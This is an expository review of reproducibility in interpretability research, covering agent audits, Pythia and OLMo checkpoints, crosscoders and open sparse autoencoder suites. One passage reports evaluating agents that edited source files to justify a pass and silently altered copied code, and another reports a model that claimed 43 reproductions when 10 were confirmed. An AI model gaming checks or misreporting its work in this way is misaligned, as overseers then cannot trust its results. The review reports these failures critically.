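The overall pass rates are close, but the human researchers were much better at reporting uncertainty. However, every generalisability failure was in a human-written repository. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code written for one architecture, a restriction the agents' tasks didn't have.

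Three human judges ran the code themselves, using the same checklists, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 that the judges had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalisability, which take people the longest to check. The paper also gives per-project averages that would add up to about 137 extra issues, so the total depends on how they are counted. In one project, the judges criticised an unexplained switch to a larger GPT-2 model, but the code switched only if the first model failed to load. The 20 failures that only humans caught tended to involve interpretation. For example, one project's report gave a neuron an average effect of +0.13 across a set of tasks, but the number came from the translation task alone.

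Bai and colleagues also tested a version of the system that read only the report and a version that saw the code but couldn't run it. Agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average, and both versions failed too many projects. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an evaluator that can't run code has to guess whether it runs, but a peer reviewer who reads only the paper has to guess too.

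### What the audit can't show

The three judges co-wrote the paper, and only one of them judged each project. Nobody measured how often two humans would agree, so it's hard to say whether 80% agreement is good. The judges also rated the quality of the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

The 30 projects also don't represent published interpretability work well. Agents wrote two thirds of them, and seven of the ten human-written ones come from papers co-authored by David Bau. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many interpretability papers have code that reproduces their results.

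The evaluating agents weren't fully reliable either. In early runs they sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this. When told to copy code and run it unchanged, they occasionally altered the copy without saying so, so the rerun no longer tested the original code.

### What a rerun preserves and a reimplementation exposes

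One of the agent-written projects looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms. The report gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the full model's, while MechEvalAgent's replication got 0.72. The original code computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which was not documented anywhere. The replicating agent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. Rerunning the original code would have used the same 20 examples and presumably given 0.66 again.

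Joseph Miller, lead author on the comparison of ablation methods discussed earlier, has found that getting the same numbers out of published code is usually straightforward. Rewriting an experiment to match the original exactly is far more likely to reveal a bug or a poor design choice, he says, because it requires working out what every step does. Miller believes that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that mostly go unnoticed. He also says that rewriting experiments this way takes a lot of time and earns little credit, and that he did it mainly because he was building a software library anyway.

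A conference audit in 2026 found a similar case outside interpretability. For one paper, the auditors had instructions from the authors to assemble a table from saved results. All three AI agents given these instructions followed them without rerunning the underlying experiments. Three more agents checked the paper without the instructions, and one traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data. The table reproduced, but that code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

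### How much agents lower the cost

The largest trials of using AI agents to check papers cover machine learning in general, and none reports separate results for interpretability. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose the experiment that would support its main claim with the fewest resources, set a tolerance for the result, and gave the agents whatever the paper's authors had released.

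The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% when there was no code. With only about 33 papers in each group, the gap between 41% and 27% could be chance, but the gap between 41% and 15% is clearer. Across all agents, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed reproduction cost $66.

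These rates are better evidence about the agents than about the papers. The failed runs used on average 29% of the available computing time, so most of the agents gave up early. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, it carried out the experiment faithfully and got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated those experiments by hand, so the cause could be the agent, random variation or the original paper. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best current agents would probably do better. They note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that includes only papers whose released code is known to work.

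The agents' own reports of success need checking too. One model reported 43 reproductions, but a separate language model that audited the logs and outputs confirmed 10. The same difficulty arose in a much larger effort, which Abid describes in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge confirmed every tested claim in 266 papers and found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of all the papers tested, but independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

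*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers of that event withdrew one accusation of error after finding that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. In the paper's own audit, the source of the threshold example, authors at the STAI-X 2026 conference first filled in a checklist for each of 36 papers, stating which figures and tables their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. Agents then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 figures and tables.

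The code produced output in 48 runs and failed in 85. Only 17 failures led to a request to the authors, because most of the others came from limits the authors had declared or from the time budget. Three of the successful runs also led to requests because their output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. The 20 requests concerned ten papers, and the most common problem was missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed every request. They closed six after an agent confirmed that the missing code had been added, without a full reproduction.

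Repeat audits of the ten papers took a median of only 40 minutes per paper. But three identical audits of the same 39 figures and tables flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them, so the result of a single audit isn't dependable.

Agents also produce research, and their developers usually publish too little for others to check it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 such agents, mostly in machine learning. Developers had released code for 20 of them (83%), but random seeds or execution traces (records of what the agent did in a run) for only nine (38%). Without these, an outsider can run the agent again but can't establish how it arrived at a published result. The survey didn't test whether any of the code still runs.

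### Replication as routine work

Two projects from 2026 are meant to make replication routine, one using agents and the other using people. In April, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside language models, announced MechInterp-Replication, Zach Goldfine's set of tools for replicating interpretability papers on different models. In an example from *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to replicate a named paper on a small Qwen model on the user's own computer, then submit the results to the project's public repository.

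The first entry was a draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts in six open models. Goldfine built the tools while still learning the field, and Lin and colleagues list additions they would like to see. The tools save data and written results but not the code or notebooks needed to repeat the replication quickly. Nobody had yet compared their output with replications done by hand. Anyone who accepts a result from the tools without checking it is therefore trusting the agent, and RECLAIM gives some reason not to trust it.

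Second Look Research, which relies more on people, began with a complaint by zroe1 on the forum LessWrong, in *zroe1's Shortform*, that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. zroe1 called one of them "mostly false" and wrote that its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup, but didn't name the paper, so nobody else can check this. zroe1 also estimated that a junior researcher could test a paper's results in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year.

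The team's founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, is less pessimistic and expects most replications to find no more than two very minor problems. The team first implements the paper from scratch, exactly as written. It then looks for limitations that are obvious in the code but absent from the paper, and checks whether the authors implemented their baselines properly. If a replication fails, the team contacts the authors. If it still can't find the cause, it publishes what it did and tried, and says the implications are unclear. The team considers a replication no more trustworthy than the original.

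In the summer of 2026, the group ran a fellowship to put this into practice. Most of its work concerns AI safety more broadly, but one project repeated an interpretability experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which tested whether a model can control its internal states. The researchers told the model to think, or not to think, about a concept, then measured how closely its activations matched the direction for that concept. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same test on the Qwen3 family of open models, with public code. Claude's weights are private, so the replication uses different models, and one additional family is fairly weak evidence that the property is general.

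The fellows often found that the released code was incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and some papers had no public code at all. The group says that once a replication works, adding a new model takes a single command or, at most, one prompt to a coding agent. It estimates that rerunning a paper on a new model costs between nothing and about $5,000. Writing up the results could take longer than the engineering, because someone had to work out which findings mattered.

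## What do training checkpoints and open corpora add?

Checkpoints and training corpora let researchers test developmental claims, which concern when a mechanism forms during training and what makes it form. Anyone can download GPT-2's final weights and rerun a study's code to check whether the model has induction heads. Final weights aren't enough to test the claim that repetition in the training text makes induction heads form suddenly, early in training, because a head that formed in 100 steps may end up looking just like one that formed over 100,000. Researchers need checkpoints to test the timing and the training corpus to test the cause. A proper experiment on the cause also requires a way to change the corpus and train again.

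### The induction-head claim

The best-known developmental claim comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. The paper measures it as the difference in loss (prediction error, in nats) between the 500th token and the 50th.

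In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed about the same. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. Induction heads formed during the same period, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change.

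"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models, and its evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is much stronger for the small ones. Altering the architecture so that a single layer could do an induction head's job led one-layer models to acquire in-context learning too, and deeper models to acquire it earlier. Ablating the induction heads in small models without feed-forward networks removed almost all in-context learning. For the large models, the paper has no ablations and data from only 15 points in training, so the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could have had a common cause. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine information across layers, which would help both induction heads and other mechanisms.

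Anthropic kept the models and their snapshots private, so outsiders couldn't fill in the missing points. Some trained small models of their own instead. In the small transformers studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss fell suddenly when induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small model to 19 numbers and finds that the three that make up an induction head drive the drop in loss. Training only those three gave much the same result, slightly faster. Both studies support the link between induction heads and the drop in loss in toy models, but neither shows that language models of different sizes go through the change at the same point. Testing that requires a family of real language models with checkpoints from early in training.

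### Pythia

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built such a family. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) complain in *Pythia* that earlier research on how models change during training had overwhelmingly used private models or checkpoints. Their suite has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed.

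Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained model, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come from every thousandth step up to 143,000. A training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the last 143 checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. No other suite in Biderman and colleagues' comparison had more than 30 checkpoints per model.

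All the models in each copy of the suite trained on the same text in the same order, and a script rebuilds the exact batch for any step. A researcher can therefore list everything a checkpoint had trained on, or compare two model sizes trained on the same data. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether models memorise text better if it comes late in training. They prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether the output matched the next 32. Memorised sequences appeared at about the same rate throughout training, so the order made little difference.

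The deduplicated Pile is useful for studying repetition. It has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it went through the corpus about one and a half times, and researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass began. The ordinary Pile has 334 billion tokens, but training stopped at 300 billion. Someone who counts a phrase in the whole Pile will therefore include text that the standard models never trained on, so Biderman and colleagues urge people to count with the released data loader.

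The current suite replaces an earlier release. EleutherAI retrained every model to remove inconsistencies, such as batch sizes that differed between models, and added the checkpoints from the first 512 steps. The old models are still available as "v0", so a replicator needs to know which version a study used.

### OLMo

Pythia's designers put consistency ahead of performance. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) builds its OLMo models to compete with other open-weight models, and also releases the training materials. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which included the training data, the training and evaluation code, and the metrics logged during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Pythia. Ai2 also published their checkpoints and logs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter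 base model is the best fully open model of its size and is only narrowly behind Llama 3.1 70B on one group of question-answering tests.

Ai2 also releases the stages between a base model, which only continues text, and the finished assistant. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the usual sequence: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses (SFT), a version trained on pairs of better and worse responses (DPO), and the final Instruct model. A researcher who finds a circuit for refusing requests in the Instruct model can use these stages to check whether the base model already had it. The newest model listed is Olmo 3.1 32B, which starts from the Olmo 3 base model of November 2025. The study also records the exact snapshot of every model it downloaded, so a replicator can use the same files even if newer versions replace them.

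When a corpus is public, people can also search it for possible sources of a model's output. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the text was in the corpus, but not that it caused the output, since the model might have produced the same text without it.

### What Pythia showed about circuits

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia to follow the circuits for four tasks through training: the indirect-object task, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a year with a later one, and making a verb agree with its subject. For models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched every checkpoint for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

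In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same in models from a different developer. The heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task.

Some attention heads in Pythia-160M changed function during training. One began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11") lost that function just as another head took it up. Performance barely changed. A paper's claim about a particular head is therefore a claim about one checkpoint, even if the paper doesn't state this.

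Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the model kept the same method as its heads changed. In the indirect-object circuit, early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads signal which name to avoid, and late heads copy the other name. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the circuit's heads by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute to that step. The ratios were mostly above 50% (above 70% for the last step) and stayed steady after the circuit formed. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used the same method, with small differences. For instance, the larger models used heads that detect duplicate tokens, but Pythia-160M didn't.

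This result is encouraging for people who study finished models, but it comes from simple tasks and one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think that more complex tasks, which models could solve in more ways, may well give different results. They left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. Every Pythia size trained on the same text in the same order, which might also explain why the circuits appeared at similar times.

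### When the change falls between checkpoints

Pythia's checkpoints are densest in the first 512 steps, but that is too early for induction heads. Dividing by 2.1 million tokens per step puts Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at steps 1,192 to 2,384. These are the nearest saved checkpoints:

| Step | Tokens | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | Before the window |
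| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | Before the window |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | Inside the window |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | After the window |

Only one checkpoint falls inside the window. Suppose induction heads form between steps 1,400 and 1,500, and in-context learning improves between steps 1,700 and 1,800. The checkpoint at step 1,000 would show neither change and the one at step 2,000 would show both, so the changes would appear to happen together, whichever came first. The checkpoints also couldn't show whether each change took 100 steps or nearly 1,000. They can confirm that both changes happen early, but they can't show that one caused the other.

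The released data and code let researchers recreate the steps between saved checkpoints. A researcher can load the checkpoint from step 1,000, continue training on the original batches, and save the model every 10 steps. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models from scratch or from the official checkpoints, using the original settings, data order and seeds. In one experiment, they treat steps 1,400 to 1,500, which fall between two saved checkpoints, as the window in which the heads emerge.

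### The same model with another seed

The original Pythia suite has one run per size and corpus, so a circuit found in Pythia-410M might be an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size. The new runs used the same corpus and settings but different seeds for the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Because both changed, we can't tell which one caused a difference between two of these runs. The team released about 7,000 checkpoints from the new runs, along with the shuffled datasets.

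Most runs went through the same phases at similar times. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average. Someone who had only one of those two runs could not have known that it was unusual.

Even normal runs disagreed about individual answers. The researchers compared the models' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

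$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, two models would give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions. Accuracy therefore hides a lot of variation between runs, and a circuit that explains why one run gets a particular question right may not exist in another.

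Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these runs to test what stays the same about 1-back attention heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. He measured them in nine seeds at each of four model sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and at 16 checkpoints, mostly from the first 1,000 steps. For each head, he averaged the share of attention that each token gave to the previous token in ten English stories.

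In every model, 1-back attention emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their strongest 1-back attention. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The location of the heads varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not. He ran the analysis on a laptop, which shows how little computing this kind of check needs once somebody else has trained the models.

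Trott measured only where the heads attended, and didn't ablate them to see what they did. He also chose an easy case on purpose, since 1-back heads are simple and the models differed only in seed and size. If these heads had varied across models, more complicated mechanisms would probably vary too, but the heads' consistency is only weak evidence about those mechanisms.

No public suite provides checkpoints from multiple training seeds for larger models. Computing costs limited PolyPythias to models of up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but those checkpoints remain unavailable.

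### Following features through training

Features are harder to follow through training than attention heads, because researchers need a dictionary that works at each stage. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M's unembedding failed on early checkpoints, and that separate dictionaries for 32 checkpoints needed many more active features. One dictionary trained across all 32 worked throughout, but it needed extra parameters for each checkpoint.

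In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched a feature in one SAE to a feature in the next if the two were active on similar tokens, with a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. Of these, 73% were already present at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M.

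The researchers then ablated all the lasting features at once and compared the damage with that from ablating about as many features that were similarly broad but hadn't lasted:

| Increase in loss (nats), with 95% interval | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similar features that didn't last | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
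| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The first two rows differ clearly in the larger model, but their intervals overlap in the smaller one. In the larger model, the narrow features also mattered more than the broad ones that hadn't lasted, which is odd if the other features are supposed to depend on the broad ones.

An SAE's features vary with its seed, so some of the apparent births and deaths could come from the SAEs. Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with new SAE seeds as a control. They used no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, although Pythia has ten, so their finding that the lasting features form early means only that most exist by step 1,000. They describe the ablation as setting the features to zero in the methods but as replacing them with an average in the results, so readers would need the code to find out which they did.

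A crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary trained on activations from several checkpoints at once, avoids the matching problem because each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each checkpoint. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each to study how the models learn to make verbs agree with subjects. Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

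To find out when a feature mattered, they estimated the effect $E_c$ of ablating it at each checkpoint $c$ and computed that checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|}$$

A feature for the word piece "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at checkpoints of 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it became less important. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Each score is a checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect across the three. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models begin with features for particular word pieces and later build more general grammatical ones. Because the scores are shares, a feature with tiny effects can score the same as an important one. To limit this problem, they looked only at the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They published the crosscoders and annotations, so others can check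 the labels.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex patterns emerge later. Both crosscoder studies suggest that simple features form first.

### What the corpus adds

Checkpoints let researchers see when something in a model formed, and the training corpus lets them test whether the amount of relevant text explains it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) does this for factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For some relations, a linear formula turns a model's internal representation of the subject ("Miles Davis") into its representation of the answer ("trumpet"), and the same formula works for other musicians. Earlier research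 had not explained why some relations have such formulas and others don't.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training batches of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, up to each of eight checkpoints. Searching for about 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit the model's representation of the subject and checking whether the answer changed as intended.

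The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the answer's. Relations nearly always had a good formula once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, or 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that threshold early or late in training. The models could sometimes recall infrequent relations even when the edits often failed. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

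The pattern was consistent enough for Merullo and colleagues to use it in reverse. They fitted a statistical model on OLMo, then used it to estimate how often answers such as "trumpet" appeared in the training data of GPT-J, an older open model. About 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used only GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy. The same approach could give a rough idea of what is in an undisclosed training corpus when the model's weights are public.

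All of this is correlational, since facts that appear together often may differ from rare ones in other ways. Changing the corpus and training again is a stronger test. Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training and repeated the rest with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the text. All four model sizes they tested showed less gender stereotyping on a test of occupations and pronouns, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring the opposite. The change in pronouns therefore caused the change in behaviour, but the researchers didn't look for the mechanism inside the models.

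Chen and colleagues did both for induction heads. They first estimated how much each training sample $z$ contributed to a given head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla f$$

$\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on $z$ would change the head's weights, $\nabla f$ describes which changes would make it a better induction head, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for how sensitive the loss is to each weight. A high score means that training on $z$ makes the head better at induction. The highest-scoring samples were repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code and strings of gibberish.

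They then retrained Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, either leaving out or duplicating the highest-scoring samples, which made up at most 10% of the total. Leaving them out delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the critical window. Repetitive text therefore seems to control how quickly induction heads form, but no small set of documents is essential.

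In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for their large models, although the models here were much smaller. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something else could link the two, and repetitive text might well improve in-context learning in other ways. They also traced influential samples in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain the models because of the cost, so they couldn't test whether removing those samples would delay anything.

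## What have open sparse autoencoder suites made checkable?

Few researchers have the computing power to train a dictionary for every layer of a large model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that, to build its set of SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind used over 20% as much computing power as was used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A suite like this is a collection of dictionaries that one team trained in the same way across a model's layers and published. Anyone who downloads it can test a claim about a particular feature, as long as they load the right dictionary and give it the right activations.

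### What has to come with the weights

A published SAE is a handful of arrays, which the user applies like this:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active, $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most of $f$ to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The arrays don't show which activation to use as $x$. Any list of the right length will produce some features, so a mistake often raises no error. For example, four of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) have activations of 2,048 numbers and SAEs with 32K features. An SAE for one of them would load on another without an error and return meaningless results.

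The user therefore needs to know the exact model, including whether it is the base or the instruct version. The Qwen team trained its SAEs on base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B, where it used the instruct version. The user also needs to know the layer and the position within it. Gemma Scope has SAEs for attention output, feed-forward output and the residual stream as it leaves each layer. SAELens, a library many researchers use to load SAEs, identifies a GPT-2 dictionary as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, which means the residual stream entering the layer. "The layer 8 residual SAE" can therefore refer to the residual stream either entering or leaving layer 8.

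Width (the number of features) and sparsity determine which file to load. Researchers usually state sparsity as L0, the average number of features active per token. Gemma Scope offers several SAEs with different L0 values for the same layer, position and width, and feature 1,000 in one does not correspond to feature 1,000 in another. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) specifies its choices well. The researchers used Gemma Scope's "canonical" SAEs, which have an L0 close to 100. Gemma Scope had no canonical set of transcoders, so they chose one by hand for each layer and listed the file paths. Width labels can also be misleading. Gemma Scope 2's technical paper lists a width of 256k and its announcement lists 262k, but both mean $2^{18}$, or 262,144.

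Normalisation is the easiest setting to get wrong. While training Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted $b_{dec}$ from each activation before encoding it. Before publishing, they moved this step into the weights, using the identity

$$W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc} = W_{enc}\,x + (b_{enc} - W_{enc}\,b_{dec})$$

Lieberum and colleagues built the subtraction of $b_{dec}$ into the encoder bias of the Gemma Scope SAEs, so users should feed in $x$ unchanged. Someone who subtracts $b_{dec}$ from the input subtracts it twice, which switches some features on and others off. Other training libraries leave the subtraction to the user, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) follows the convention of whichever library trained the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues also divided the activations by a constant during training and then rescaled the weights to compensate.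 Rescaling the weights can't compensate in OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, because their training normalised each token's activation separately, so users have to repeat the normalisation.

SAELens loads an SAE with its configuration when given a release name and an SAE identifier, as the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows. A paper that gives both, plus the library version, saves a replicator a lot of guessing. Some settings still aren't in the configuration. For example, Lieberum and colleagues left out the beginning-of-sequence token when they trained Gemma Scope, so the SAEs' features at that position aren't reliable, but TransformerLens adds the token by default.

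### From 12 dictionaries to thousands

In early 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* introduced 12 SAEs, one per layer, with about 25,000 features each. They were trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public corpus. The release included the weights, training code and a score for every layer. GPT-2 Small's loss is 3.3, and replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised it to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

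Because the code was public, a reader found a bug in it within a day. The training used a step called ghost gradients to revive features that had stopped activating. The code passed each dead feature's input through a function that turns negative numbers into zero. A dead feature's input is negative, so the correction never reached the weights that decide when it activates. The developer had credited ghost gradients with the low number of dead features, but after further experiments concluded that the SAEs were still good and that their smaller size could explain the low number. With only the weights, users could have confirmed the scores but not found the mistake in the explanation.

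Later suites are much larger:

| Suite | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | More than 400 SAEs in the main release and 2,000 in all, with 16,000 to 1 million features each; transcoders for 2B |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs and transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and instruct | SAEs at three positions and transcoders for every layer; crosscoders on four layers |
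| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 groups of residual-stream SAEs, covering every layer, with 32K to 128K features each |

Readers can reconstruct the main Gemma Scope count of 408 SAEs by multiplying three positions by two widths by 68 layers (26 in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B model). Qwen-Scope's 14 groups contain 544 SAEs.

OpenAI published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2, but not the one it trained on GPT-4. The interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The instruct dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) are the base dictionaries trained further on chats, so researchers can compare the two. The team also trained dictionaries with extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity. In *Announcing Gemma Scope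 2*, Google DeepMind says it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hopes the suite will be useful to others.

Licences vary between releases. Google released both Gemma Scope suites under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, but the Gemma 2 models have a custom licence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists an Apache 2.0 licence for Llama Scope's transcoders. For another set of transcoders, covering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the study relied on the developer's permission, so replicators would need to ask for their own.

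The main thing missing from these releases is the training text. Google trained Gemma Scope on the same kind of text as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and the Qwen team used in-house pretraining data, but neither corpus is public. Google DeepMind links to a tutorial notebook for training SAEs of the same type, so an outsider can repeat the method, but without the text they can't repeat the training run behind a given dictionary.

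### What a Neuronpedia page shows

Most people first encounter these dictionaries through Neuronpedia. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that the site began in 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons and for a while included a game in which players explained them. About half of the game's 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin made the code public in March 2025, along with more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, 60 million features and 50 million explanations. Researchers can run their own copy of the site with private dictionaries, or download the data and test the explanations in bulk. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, licenses the code and data under the MIT licence.

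To make a feature page, Neuronpedia runs sample text through the model and the SAE and records where the feature is active. One feature was active on 0.041% of its sample, or roughly 1,300 of about 3.1 million tokens (24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each). The page shows the passages with the strongest activations and the tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises or lowers most. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the feature activates, steer the model by changing the feature's strength, or fetch the page's data through an API. Neuronpedia also hosts other tools, including a viewer for attribution graphs.

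A language model usually writes the label by guessing what the top activations have in common. Visitors can vote on it or write their own, and only some labels have a score. For the feature described above, GPT-4o mini wrote "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". But the tokens that the feature promotes most are "typical", "example" and "sample", along with words for "example" in other languages. The feature might respond to user-interface text, or it might help the model introduce an example, which technical documents often do. A user could test these explanations by checking whether the feature activates on user-interface text without examples and on examples about something else, then steering with the feature to see what the model writes.

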